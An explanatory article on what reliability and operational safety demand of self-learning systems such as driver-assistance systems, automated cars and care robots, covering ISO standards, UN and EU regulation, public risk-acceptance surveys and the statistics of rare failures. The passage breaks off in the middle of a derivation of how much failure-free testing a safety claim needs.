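# Reliability and operational safety as conditions for deploying self-learning systems that interact with people

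## What the requirement says and the terms it uses

Self-learning systems are machines, robots and computer programs whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data, whereas conventional machines follow rules that a programmer wrote by hand. Some self-learning systems work in direct contact with people. A driver-assistance system helps steer, brake or accelerate a car, and a care robot helps look after a person, for example by lifting, feeding or guiding them. A mistake by such a machine can injure someone before anybody has time to react.

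Germany's Plattform Lernende Systeme describes itself in *Concentrating knowledge, illustrating perspectives* as a forum for experts from science, industry and society. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research launched it in 2017 at the suggestion of acatech, the German academy of science and engineering. On an undated web page, *IT Security*, the platform argues that where self-learning systems become standard will depend largely on their reliability and operational safety, above all when they interact directly with people. It gives assistance robots in nursing care and driver-assistance systems as examples, and it sets two conditions. First, the system must show no undesirable behaviour and cause no harm when faced with a sudden event that nobody anticipated during development. Second, people must not only set the system's goals but also be in control of it, or be able to regain control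 safely.

Earlier on the same page, the platform makes a stricter demand, that self-learning systems be "100% reliable" and secure against attack. No engineered product meets that standard, because parts wear out, sensors have a limited range, and a road or a nursing home produces more situations than anyone can test. Taken literally, the first condition is just as absolute, since a guarantee of no harm after any unforeseen event would rule out every car now on the road.

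Engineers work to a weaker standard. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), calls for the absence of "unreasonable risk". For care robots, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) calls on makers to eliminate risks or reduce them to an acceptable level. Checking either requirement takes a criterion for how much risk is acceptable, and the 2021 draft of ISO 21448 gives two ways to find one. A developer can use traffic statistics to derive a tolerable rate of one accident per so many kilometres, or compare a fault with something drivers already cope with, such as comparing an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a gust of side wind. How strict the criterion is depends on laws, standards and public opinion. Developers argue that they have met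 it in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

### Reliability and safety

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives the usual definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. A companion entry, also titled *reliability*, defines reliability as a measure, R(t₁, t₂), which is the probability that an item performs as required from time t₁ to time t₂ under given conditions. R(t) is the same probability counted from the start of use. If R(1,000 hours) is 0.99 for a certain robot, a nursing home with a hundred of them should expect about one to fail within its first thousand hours of use. A 100% reliable robot would have R(t) = 1 for every t.

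Two phrases in the definition limit what a buyer can learn from the reliability figure. "Under given conditions" means that a figure measured in dry corridors does not apply to a wet bathroom. "As required" refers to written requirements, so a machine can behave badly in an event that no requirement covers and still count as reliable.

Operational safety means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm while the system is in use, including when it fails or encounters something new. A system can be safe or reliable without being both. For example, a robot that lifts patients out of bed is unreliable if it often fails to start, but it is safe as long as a carer is there to do the lifting. If the robot completes every lift it begins, it may be perfectly reliable, but it is unsafe if it keeps lifting while the patient's arm is caught in the bed rail.

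Safety depends on a machine's surroundings as well as the machine itself, so a safe machine can become unsafe when its surroundings change. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson uses a gun to illustrate this. Firing it in an empty desert harms nobody, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall is dangerous, even though the gun works equally well in both places. Her engineering example is the guidance software of the Ariane 4 rocket, which was safe in that launcher but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. Leveson also reports that, in hundreds of accident reports, virtually every system had a probabilistic risk assessment showing that the accident would not happen. These reports cover only systems that had accidents, so they are not evidence of how often such assessments are wrong overall, but they do show that a good reliability figure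 is poor protection against events outside its assumptions.

Although reliability and safety are distinct, a part's reliability is a safety matter when safety depends on that part working, as with a brake or an emergency stop.

### Cars and care robots

ISO breaks the driving task into steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts vehicles by how much of this task a system takes over.

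| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly and stays responsible |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task under set conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | Does the whole driving task under set conditions, and handles its own failures | Need not intervene while the system is engaged |
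| 5 | As level 4, wherever a human could drive | Need not intervene while the system is engaged |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and levels 3 to 5 are automated driving. A system's operational design domain is the set of places, circumstances and uses for which developers design and release it, such as motorways in daylight. When the system leaves that domain or a sensor ices over, the car has to be brought to a lower-risk state, which engineers call the fallback. Up to level 3 a person usually performs the fallback, but at level 4 there may be nobody at the wheel to do so.

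The platform's second condition requires different things at different levels. In some manoeuvres it cannot mean human intervention. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that an automatic emergency brake has to act faster than any human can. The driver therefore cannot supervise the manoeuvre while it happens. Human control then consists of the limits engineers set beforehand and a safe handover once the car has slowed.

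ISO's standard for care robots distinguishes three types. A mobile servant robot moves around and does errands, such as fetching objects. A physical assistant robot supports the user's body, as a powered exoskeleton does. A person carrier robot transports someone. The standard excludes toys, industrial robots, machines faster than 20 km/h and robots that count as medical devices, so a patient lift may fall under other rules. Its successor, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the approval stage by June 2026 and covers commercial as well as personal use.

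Closeness to the body matters at least as much as the type. *KI in der Robotik* (Beyerer and Kirchner, 2025), a white paper for the platform, describes a range from robots that carry laundry to robots that may in future hand a drink to a person in need of care, open the bottle and help them drink.

### Which parts learn, and when

Self-driving cars and care robots repeatedly sense their surroundings, plan an action and carry it out. In 2022 Rueß and Burton found that developers often built the sensing stage with neural networks, which learn from examples to recognise a cyclist or a kerb, but usually built the planning stage with conventional software. They also noted exceptions, such as an experimental Nvidia car in which a single network turned camera images into steering commands. The difference matters for safety because engineers can inspect hand-written planning rules line by line, but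 have no comparable way to determine how a network will respond to an image that was not in its training data.

Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Mission statement* defines self-learning systems broadly, including any machine, robot or program that learns from data and then completes tasks without specific programming for each step. This covers both frozen models, which change after release only through a deliberate update, and continued learning, in which the system's behaviour keeps changing during use. For example, a robot that records its working day and receives a new, tested model from its maker a month later has a frozen model, while one that adjusts its grip after every cup it hands over is still learning.

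A test result describes the model as it was when tested, and a model that keeps learning soon changes. Rueß and Burton argue that current safety standards assume engineers completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation begins, which leaves it unclear how the standards could apply to a system that keeps adapting. Beyerer and Kirchner likewise find that official requirements for certifying robots that keep learning are still lacking, and they call for binding ones. They add that a user may teach such a robot something wrong, a hazard that does not arise with models that have stopped learning. Developers would therefore have to decide who may teach a robot, what they may teach it, and how.

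### Broken parts and functional insufficiencies

A car may brake too late for a pedestrian because a camera cable has come loose or another part has failed. Car makers deal with such cases under an older standard, ISO 26262, which assumes the intended design is safe and addresses faults that make the car depart from it. The car may also brake late with every part working, because its detector was trained on too few examples of people in wheelchairs. This is a functional insufficiency, and ISO wrote ISO 21448 to address it.

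For outward-looking sensors, *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a light detector that has lost sensitivity under ISO 26262, and a healthy sensor whose view is blocked by airborne droplets or dust under ISO 21448. Some cases fall under both standards, such as a cracked lens that lets moisture condense inside.

A functional insufficiency causes harm only under certain circumstances. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) gives ISO's term for such circumstances, a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a car approaching an area that its sensors cannot see into. The insufficiency is that the car cannot correctly predict what a pedestrian hidden there will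 do, and it arises because the specification did not mention hidden areas. The triggering condition is the presence of a pedestrian in the hidden area. If learned models do the perceiving and deciding, the same gap appears in the training data, and the remedy includes requiring the training set to contain labelled hidden areas.

### Known and unknown situations

ISO 21448 classifies the situations a vehicle can meet by whether the developers know of them and whether the system is safe in them.

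| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the developers have examined it and the system copes | Area 2: the developers know of the problem and must deal with it |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has examined it, and the system would cope | Area 3: nobody has found the problem yet |

The hidden pedestrian belonged to Area 3 until an engineer thought of it, which moved it to Area 2. A better model or a lower speed near parked vans could then move it to Area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates the move from Area 3 to Area 2 in simulation. A program generates layouts with clutter, blocked views or narrow passages and runs a navigating machine through each one. A function g measures whether the machine stays within its safety limits. If g falls below zero at any point in the run, the program flags the layout as an Area 3 find.

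No search of this kind finds every scenario in Area 3. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers who follow ISO 21448 must therefore also show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios meets their acceptance criterion, and must monitor the vehicles in use. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) object that ISO gives no guidance on setting a numerical criterion for this remaining risk, and that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably be left in complex systems. The standard aims to make these triggering conditions rare. The platform's first condition concerns what happens when one of them occurs anyway. For such cases, Burton and McDermid want resilience, the ability of a system to cope with what its makers did not foresee.

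Rueß and Burton cite a fatal Tesla crash that happened with the car's driver-assistance system engaged. Four factors combined to cause it: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Each is ordinary on its own, but testing only ten settings of each would require 10,000 combinations, and engineers would first have to realise that these were the four factors to vary. Such a failure can happen even when every part is working. It also undermines the second condition, because a system gives no warning of an object it has not detected, so the driver has to notice the truck unaided.

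The same pattern could occur in a nursing home where a mobile servant robot brings drinks to the bedside. Its developers have tested it among chairs, walking frames and people's legs. One evening a resident starts using oxygen, and a thin transparent tube runs across the floor. The robot's learned detector classifies the tube as floor. A wheel catches the tube, which is too soft to trigger the bumper, and the robot drives on, pulling the mask from the resident's face. The robot has delivered the drink on time, so the trip counts as a success by the measure of reliability. The resident cannot reach the stop button from the bed, and no alarm calls the carer next door.

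*Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues that thorough hazard analysis can prevent whole classes of accident in a complex system, even though nobody can usually predict every scenario. Beyerer and Kirchner give the example of an exoskeleton whose motors could in principle turn the wearer's shoulder through a full circle. A mechanical stop blocks this movement whatever the software has wrongly learned. In the nursing home, a cap on the robot's pulling force would limit the harm from a snagged tube, blanket or dressing-gown cord. Its designers would have to foresee that the robot might drag something, but they would not have to identify each object in advance.

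## The level of safety that laws, standards and the public demand

A cap on a robot's pulling force limits the harm from a snagged tube, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining harm is acceptable. For cars, governments have begun to decide this through international rules that compare the machine with a good human driver. For care robots, European law focuses more on who checks the machine before it goes on sale. Surveys suggest that many people want self-driving cars to be safer, relative to human drivers, than the new rules require.

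### Driver assistance

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum where countries agree on vehicle rules. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) came into force on 22 September 2024 and covers level 2 systems, so the driver stays responsible at all times. The manufacturer declares the limits within which the system can help, but UNECE accepts that the system may still fail to recognise some conditions, because the driver is there to deal with them. The required level of safety therefore applies to the car and driver together.

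The wording of each requirement shows how firm it is. If a system "shall" do something, it must do so in every relevant test. If it "shall aim to", it should normally succeed, although circumstances may prevent it. "Shall be designed to" is used for behaviour that is hard to test directly, so an assessor examines the design instead. This last wording applies to obeying traffic rules during a manoeuvre that the system starts by itself. An approved car can therefore still break a local rule while changing lanes, and UNECE relies on the driver to compensate.

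This demands a lot of the driver's attention, and UNECE itself warns that the better the system is, the less closely people watch it. The car must therefore check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that their eyes are on the road, or both, and it must come to a stop if the driver ignores its warnings. These checks detect only physical signs, so a driver who faces the road while thinking about something else passes them. Experiments on supervision show how much such inattention matters.

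To get approval, a maker describes the design to an approval authority, which audits the documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. After release, the maker must monitor the system in use. The most serious events are collisions that injure someone badly enough to need medical assistance or that set off an airbag. Such a collision counts even if the system was on standby, so a maker cannot leave out a crash because the system stopped steering a moment before impact.

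The Council of the EU listed Regulation 171 among the rules due for amendment in June 2026. The UN forum adopted amendments to roughly 90 regulations that month. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes them as clarifications that ensure existing rules still apply to vehicles with automated driving systems, including those without a steering wheel or pedals.

### Two tests for automated driving

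On 24 June 2026 the same forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It voted twice on identical texts because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals, while Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that doesn't provide for this. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in the first vote, which was unanimous. The United States, Canada and China were among the 13 countries that voted for the text under the 1998 agreement.

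Neither vote put a rule into force immediately. The treaty procedure for Regulation 185 takes longer than the month or so that UN News expected for the rules. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027, and until then it is formally a draft. Under the 1998 agreement, members start their own procedures for adopting all or part of the text, and a country that cannot do so notifies the forum, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The June vote by itself changed no American law.

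Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* states the central principle that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the wording of the risk test to ISO 26262, the car industry's older standard for faults. That standard defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts. Unlike the driver test, the risk test doesn't compare the machine with a person, so a car could pass the driver test and still fail the risk test. For example, every car in a fleet might drive as well as a careful human until a network fault makes all of them stop at once, blocking the roads to a hospital. A regulator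 could find that risk unreasonable even though no single car had driven worse than a careful person would.

The draft also contained stricter requirements, including that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions" and that it must comply with traffic rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles in the United States, supported the draft overall but called the collision requirement unachievable, because dirt can cover sensors, other people behave unpredictably and every car needs some distance to stop. It wanted both requirements rewritten in terms of unreasonable risk.

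*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) supports part of that complaint. Since developers cannot remove all risk, a law that treats safety as absolute leaves them unsure what they must do, or keeps the technology off the road. However, the word "cause" makes the collision clause narrower than it looks. A stationary car hit from behind has not caused the collision. The difficult cases are those in which both sides contributed, and the Alliance concedes that the draft recognises that causation is complex.

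### The evidence makers must supply

Regulation 185 and its global counterpart require the maker of an automated driving system to run an audited safety management system, a set of company procedures that covers the driving system from design to retirement. The maker must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and must show that its simulations are credible. It presents its argument that the system is safe in a safety case. After release, the maker must monitor and report on performance, and each vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

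The rules mostly lack a fixed test. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces a session report in which Japan's representative explained that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses an earlier UN rule, Regulation 157, to illustrate the difference. That rule specifies a following distance, which a tester can check in each scenario and mark as passed or failed. It gives no strict metric for general safety requirements, so the manufacturer has to argue that the system meets them and support the argument with measurements.

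*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, reports that under the draft, authorities judge whether the test environments were suitable and may require demonstrations, audits or extra tests. The quality of the assessment therefore depends heavily on the assessors' skill. Under the 1958 agreement, one authority's approval also allows a car to be sold in the other member countries. In response to a question from Switzerland, the British representative said that the rules on an authority's competence apply only to the authority granting the approval, not to countries that receive an approved car. A car with a weak safety case could thus reach many countries after approval by the least demanding authority.

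The Alliance worries instead that the draft never defines how much validation is sufficient, so testing could go on without end. Both problems come from the decision to rely on judgement. A fixed list of tests would avoid them, but developers could tune a car to pass those tests, and the list would cover only situations its writers had thought of. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, describes the rules as a beginning and not as definitive validation of the technology.

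### How good a competent and careful driver is

In Britain, automated vehicles are expected to be safer than the average driver. The Department for Transport says so in *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety principles the government must publish under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and skilled people who are sometimes careless. Because a machine is never drunk, it could beat that average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person.

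Britain's Law Commissions had earlier considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone who answered their consultation wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer. When the government later proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents thought it was too low, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet it.

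Turning the phrase into a measurement is harder. Under the proposed guidance for the UN rules in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers choose the method but must explain how they define the driver and apply the comparison. The document lists two broad approaches without recommending either.

One approach compares the automated system with a reference driver, a model of a person with, for example, a certain reaction time and braking force. Engineers put both through the same simulated events. If a child runs out from behind a van and the model driver stops in time, the system must stop too. If the model driver also hits the child, the system's collision does not show that it is worse. The result depends on the numbers in the model. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so adding half a second to the model's reaction time moves its stopping point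 about 7 metres further on and turns some of the system's failures into passes. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* calls the question of which collisions a competent driver can prevent an important research topic. The Alliance also objects that the draft sets no baseline and no way of showing that a system has reached it.

The other approach is to assess how the vehicle behaves. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle certification agency have adapted the examiners' marking scheme for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering defining a careful driver as one good enough to enter training as a driving examiner. Lay people can follow such an assessment, and it produces results before any cars go on sale. But an examiner can assume that a human learner has many abilities, such as recognising a person in fancy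 dress or on crutches. An hour of smooth driving does not show that an automated car can do this, because its detector learned from a particular set of images. A behavioural test is therefore good evidence about ordinary driving but weak evidence about the unanticipated situation in the platform's first condition.

The British government has also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Showing that a car meets such a target would take large volumes of data, and Britain has no self-driving vehicles deployed at scale. Risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. The figures would be available only after the minister had authorised the car. The government also argues against a standard higher than "competent and careful", because nobody has defined one and because British requirements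 beyond the UN rules would delay cars that could save lives.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) disagrees about the level and wants developers to aim above the safety that drivers now achieve, as measured by recent accident data for the same area and kind of service. It warns that using old national averages as the benchmark could make roads less safe. If an automated parking service only had to match the accident rate of drivers decades ago, it could pass while being more dangerous than the drivers it replaced. The British draft partly meets this concern, since under it human comparison data should come from similar places and from drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding.

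### Approval before sale and self-certification

In countries that use the 1958 agreement's approval system, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. In the United States, the maker certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the government can investigate afterwards. American law requires these standards to be stated in objective, measurable terms so that a company can determine for itself whether it complies. Koopman and Widen note that the standards mainly test conventional safety features, not automated driving.

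On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in a small number of Cybercabs, which have no brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. Tesla had told the regulator, NHTSA, that the cars met all applicable federal standards. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit query covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles on the day the service began. It is examining the process and data behind Tesla's certification, including how much it depends on Tesla's decision that some standards do not apply to the car.

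Much depends on which standards are "applicable". If a standard describes how a brake pedal must work, a car without a pedal either violates the standard or falls outside it, and under self-certification the maker is the first to decide which. The regulator uses an audit query to request the maker's reasoning, and sending one does not mean it has found the car unsafe. Passengers were already riding in the cars when the regulator began to check the paperwork.

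NHTSA has also proposed rewriting the brake standard for vehicles without pedals, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It has withdrawn AV STEP, a voluntary programme proposed in January 2025 under which it would have evaluated automated vehicles. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) sought comments on guidance for exemptions that would let companies deploy automated vehicles commercially.

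The American system has the advantage that anyone with the right equipment can repeat its objective tests and get the same result. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that checking a company's internal procedures sets no minimum level of performance and depends on the assessor's judgement. It also doubts that outside assessors have the technical capacity to judge a system across the full range of real traffic. That is a fair criticism of the UN approach, but an objective brake test does not measure whether the software will detect a cyclist. For such failures the American system relies on NHTSA's power to act on defects. People may get hurt before the agency acts because, as Koopman and Widen observe, it usually looks for a pattern of incidents before it treats a behaviour as a defect.

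### Care robots

The 2014 ISO standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, is under revision, and national standards bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024. Under the draft, designers should address most hazards by first making them impossible or harmless, then adding protective devices, and then warning the user about whatever remains. A further clause covers how to verify the result.

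The draft has clauses on autonomous decisions, sensing the travel surface, collisions and moving a robot in an emergency, all of which are relevant to the robot that mistook an oxygen tube for floor. The dependability it requires of a safety function depends on how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and whether the person could avoid it. A resident in bed cannot step away from a slow robot as a healthy adult can, so the same stopping function should have to meet a stricter requirement at the bedside than in a hotel corridor.

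The draft is less definite about testing. Its only binding annex deals with the performance of safety functions. Two other annexes give example evaluation methods that makers need not follow, one for robots that ride in lifts and one for braking distance. Researchers have to establish in the laboratory how hard a robot may press on a body. If makers choose their own methods, two of them can both claim that their robots meet the standard after quite different trials, and a nursing home that compares the robots will need to see the test reports.

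The Machinery Regulation will be the binding law in the European Union, replacing a directive from 2006. The page *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025) from EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, says it applies from 20 January 2027, but the summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* gives 14 January. The regulation sets essential health and safety requirements and leaves most technical detail to standards. It excludes motor vehicles but is expressly intended to cover autonomous mobile robots.

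An independent body must assess whether machinery in six categories complies. Four of the categories are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts and certain guards. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function, and machines with built-in systems of this kind. For those machines, the independent body assesses only the built-in system.

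A care robot may contain several learned parts, and the rule treats them differently depending on whether they ensure a safety function. A neural network that recognises people and stops the arm before it touches them does so, and could need outside assessment. A network that only understands spoken requests for tea would not, and neither would a simple pressure-sensitive bumper that stops the robot. The law thus gives makers a reason to keep learned components out of safety functions where a simpler device will do. This is often good engineering, although a bumper acts only after contact, which a camera can prevent.

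The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and there is a dispute over whether it covers models that are frozen at release, as most learned components in use are. Intertek's *Embracing a safety-first approach that addresses the inherent complexities of AI systems* (2025) argues that it does, because their behaviour still comes from training and is hard to predict. Intertek tests and certifies products, so it would gain business from a broad rule.

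The opposing reading, that the rule covers only models that keep learning, is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words. A model that cannot change does not evolve, and an assessor can test the same version that customers will use. Intertek itself lists extra dangers of continued learning, such as a model drifting away from its tested behaviour or losing something it had learned. But this reading would exclude most of the learned safety functions on the market, including any detector that overlooks wheelchair users. The broad reading is safer, but the wording does not clearly support it. A maker with a frozen model will have to ask for outside assessment or accept the risk that an authority later decides it was required.

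Medical devices follow separate rules from other machines, though a care home may have both. The boundary depends more on purpose than on the type of machine. ISO keeps the medical exclusion in its draft, yet a published overview of the draft lists rehabilitation exoskeletons among its uses. Under the EU's 2017 medical device regulation, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as treating disease or compensating for a disability. A powered leg support sold to warehouse workers may therefore be a machine, while nearly the same hardware sold to people who cannot walk unaided is a medical device.

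### What people say they would accept

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept traffic risks of various sizes. One group answered about self-driving vehicles and the other about human-driven ones. The researchers compared the levels of risk that equal shares of the two groups accepted and found that self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for the risk to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than that of current traffic.

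In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) used three studies with 4,566 participants to examine why people demand such high levels of safety from self-driving cars. They point to two biases, a tendency to distrust algorithms and most people's belief that they drive better than average. Someone who thinks they are safer than 80% of drivers will see a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver as less safe than driving themselves. Not everyone who thinks they drive better than average can be right, but the belief still affects whether they will buy or ride in the car.

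More recent British evidence is mixed. In six workshops that the government commissioned in three locations, participants expressed moderate support for the "careful and competent" standard, and their support rose once they understood that it is higher than the average. Participants found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and one suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. In a separate survey, cited by the Department for Transport, the consultancy DG Cities found that safety was not a priority for many respondents, but that a standard above that of careful and competent drivers could raise public support significantly.

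People's answers about acceptable risk are a poor basis for a numerical safety target. People cannot tell from experience whether a car is twice or five times as safe as a human driver, because serious crashes are rare in both cases. Those who accept or refuse a risk on a questionnaire may act differently when offered a cheap ride, or after a crash makes the news. The workshop participants readily described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and keeping to a suitable speed, but tended not to use statistics. Survey respondents asked for an acceptable death rate may therefore give a figure they had never considered before. Consultations have the further weakness that respondents choose to take part and often have a stake in the result.

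None of these studies covered care robots, and their figures do not apply to them. Being lifted out of bed is unlike sharing a road with strangers, and a resident who depends on help may have little freedom to refuse it.

### Is the absence of unreasonable risk enough?

The workshop participants' preference for describing behaviour resembles an argument by Koopman and Widen, a safety engineer and a legal scholar. They think the industry's usual definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk, is too weak a test once no human driver is there to make up for what engineers left out.

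Developers following ISO 26262 typically list the hazards, analyse each one and reduce its risk until it is not unreasonable by itself. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the remaining risks. Suppose a car has 1,000 separate hazards, each of which would kill one person every 10 billion kilometres on average. Each looks negligible, but together they would cause a death every 10 million kilometres. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, recommends adding up the risks, but leaves whoever writes the safety case to define "safe".

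Even if a system reduces total deaths, the distribution of the remaining deaths can be unacceptable. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people a year had been dying on the roads, 20 of them pedestrians, the new total would be 50, including 40 pedestrians. Pedestrians would have good reason to object, even though deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10.

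Other harms hardly appear in crash statistics. The San Francisco fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, often because a car had stopped when it could not handle a situation. Stopping was the cautious choice, but it delayed fire crews behind the car. No case definitely showed that anyone had been harmed as a result. Eleven of the 74 cases happened in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district, though this may partly reflect the district's unusually high number of emergency calls.

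Koopman and Widen also object to the assumption in ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a broken part, that developers can reduce the risk enough before release. If the remaining hazards are many and each is very rare, testing may find only a small share of them, and a developer may unknowingly misjudge the total.

They instead define safety as meeting a set of constraints, only one of which is a limit on total risk. A car might have to clear the lane whenever a fire engine approaches with its siren on, whatever its software calculates about the chance of a crash. A fleet might have to avoid a street where one of its cars is already stuck. Rolling through a stop sign would be unacceptable even if a study showed that it prevented rear-end collisions.

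Koopman and Widen argue that a standard should state explicitly what it means by unreasonable risk, because a company that wants to comply at low cost will choose the narrowest reading. They expected defenders of the current definition to reply that it already covers all this, since it treats risk as unreasonable when society's moral concepts make it so.

Regulators have kept unreasonable risk as the general test but added specific duties. The UN draft would require a car to stay where it is after a collision until a road safety agent directs it to move. This addresses a case in which a robotaxi struck a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged them while pulling over. Britain's draft principles require safe interaction with emergency services and rule out any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users. These duties are constraints in Koopman and Widen's sense, though neither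 draft adopts their definition.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, wants fewer absolute duties and more weight on unreasonable risk, which can allow for unavoidable collisions. It points out that help may take a long time to arrive in some parts of the United States. A car with a duty to stay put could then remain in a dangerous place, such as a live motorway lane at night. This is a weakness of fixed constraints, because two of them can conflict in a situation that nobody foresaw, and Koopman and Widen's definitions do not settle which should take priority. If everything is left to an overall judgement of risk, however, a company can trade one group's safety for another's without telling either group.

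## Statistical reasoning about averages, rare failures and test mileage

Two robots with the same success rate can differ in how serious their failures are. A nursing home might be choosing between two robots that lift residents out of bed, each of which completes 99.9% of its transfers and so fails about 100 times in 100,000. The first robot fails only by not starting, which leaves the resident in bed until a carer arrives. The second drops the resident in one of every fifty failures, or about twice in 100,000 transfers.

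A trial can easily miss the difference. In 10,000 transfers, the home should expect ten failures from each robot, but only 0.2 drops from the second. The chance of seeing no drop is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. Even with 100,000 transfers, that chance is about 14%.

### What an average leaves out

An average over all conditions can hide a dangerous failure rate in one of them. Suppose a car's detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in dry weather and one in 50 in heavy rain, and 2% of its encounters with pedestrians happen in heavy rain. Its overall miss rate is about 1.4 in 1,000, which looks close to the dry-weather figure, although the detector misses pedestrians twenty times as often in heavy rain.

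Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, and estimate a separate failure rate for each. They tried this on a detector trained on road images. The separate estimates revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall rate had hidden. However, each situation then needs its own evidence. If heavy rain makes up 2% of ordinary driving, a developer who doesn't seek it out must drive fifty miles on average to collect one mile in heavy rain.

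Averages also hide failures that many machines share, such as a network fault that stops a whole fleet. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, add a faulty update and a power cut that puts out the traffic lights. A fleet that has one crash a day and a fleet that has its only 365 crashes of the year on one afternoon have the same yearly average, but the second could overwhelm a city's ambulances. The second fleet would also have had no crashes before that afternoon, so a forecast based on its record would have been badly wrong.

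The total number of injuries or deaths doesn't show who was hurt. A driving system could halve road deaths overall but double pedestrian deaths. A lifting robot could reduce injuries overall but drop more residents who have lost a limb, because its training data included few people like them.

Comparing two averages is fair only if they cover similar conditions. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest. An automated car that stays on good roads in fine weather could have a lower death rate than the state average without driving any better than a person would there. New cars also tend to have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. If the braking prevents more crashes than the driving software adds, the car will look safer than the average vehicle, even though it would be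 safer with the software switched off.

### How much failure-free use a claim needs

Suppose a system fails with probability r on each trial, where a trial might be one mile or one transfer, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. A tester who wants to claim that the failure rate is below r has to make a lucky pass unlikely. If C is the confidence the tester wants, a system with failure rate r should have at most a 1 − C chance of getting through the test without a failure. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

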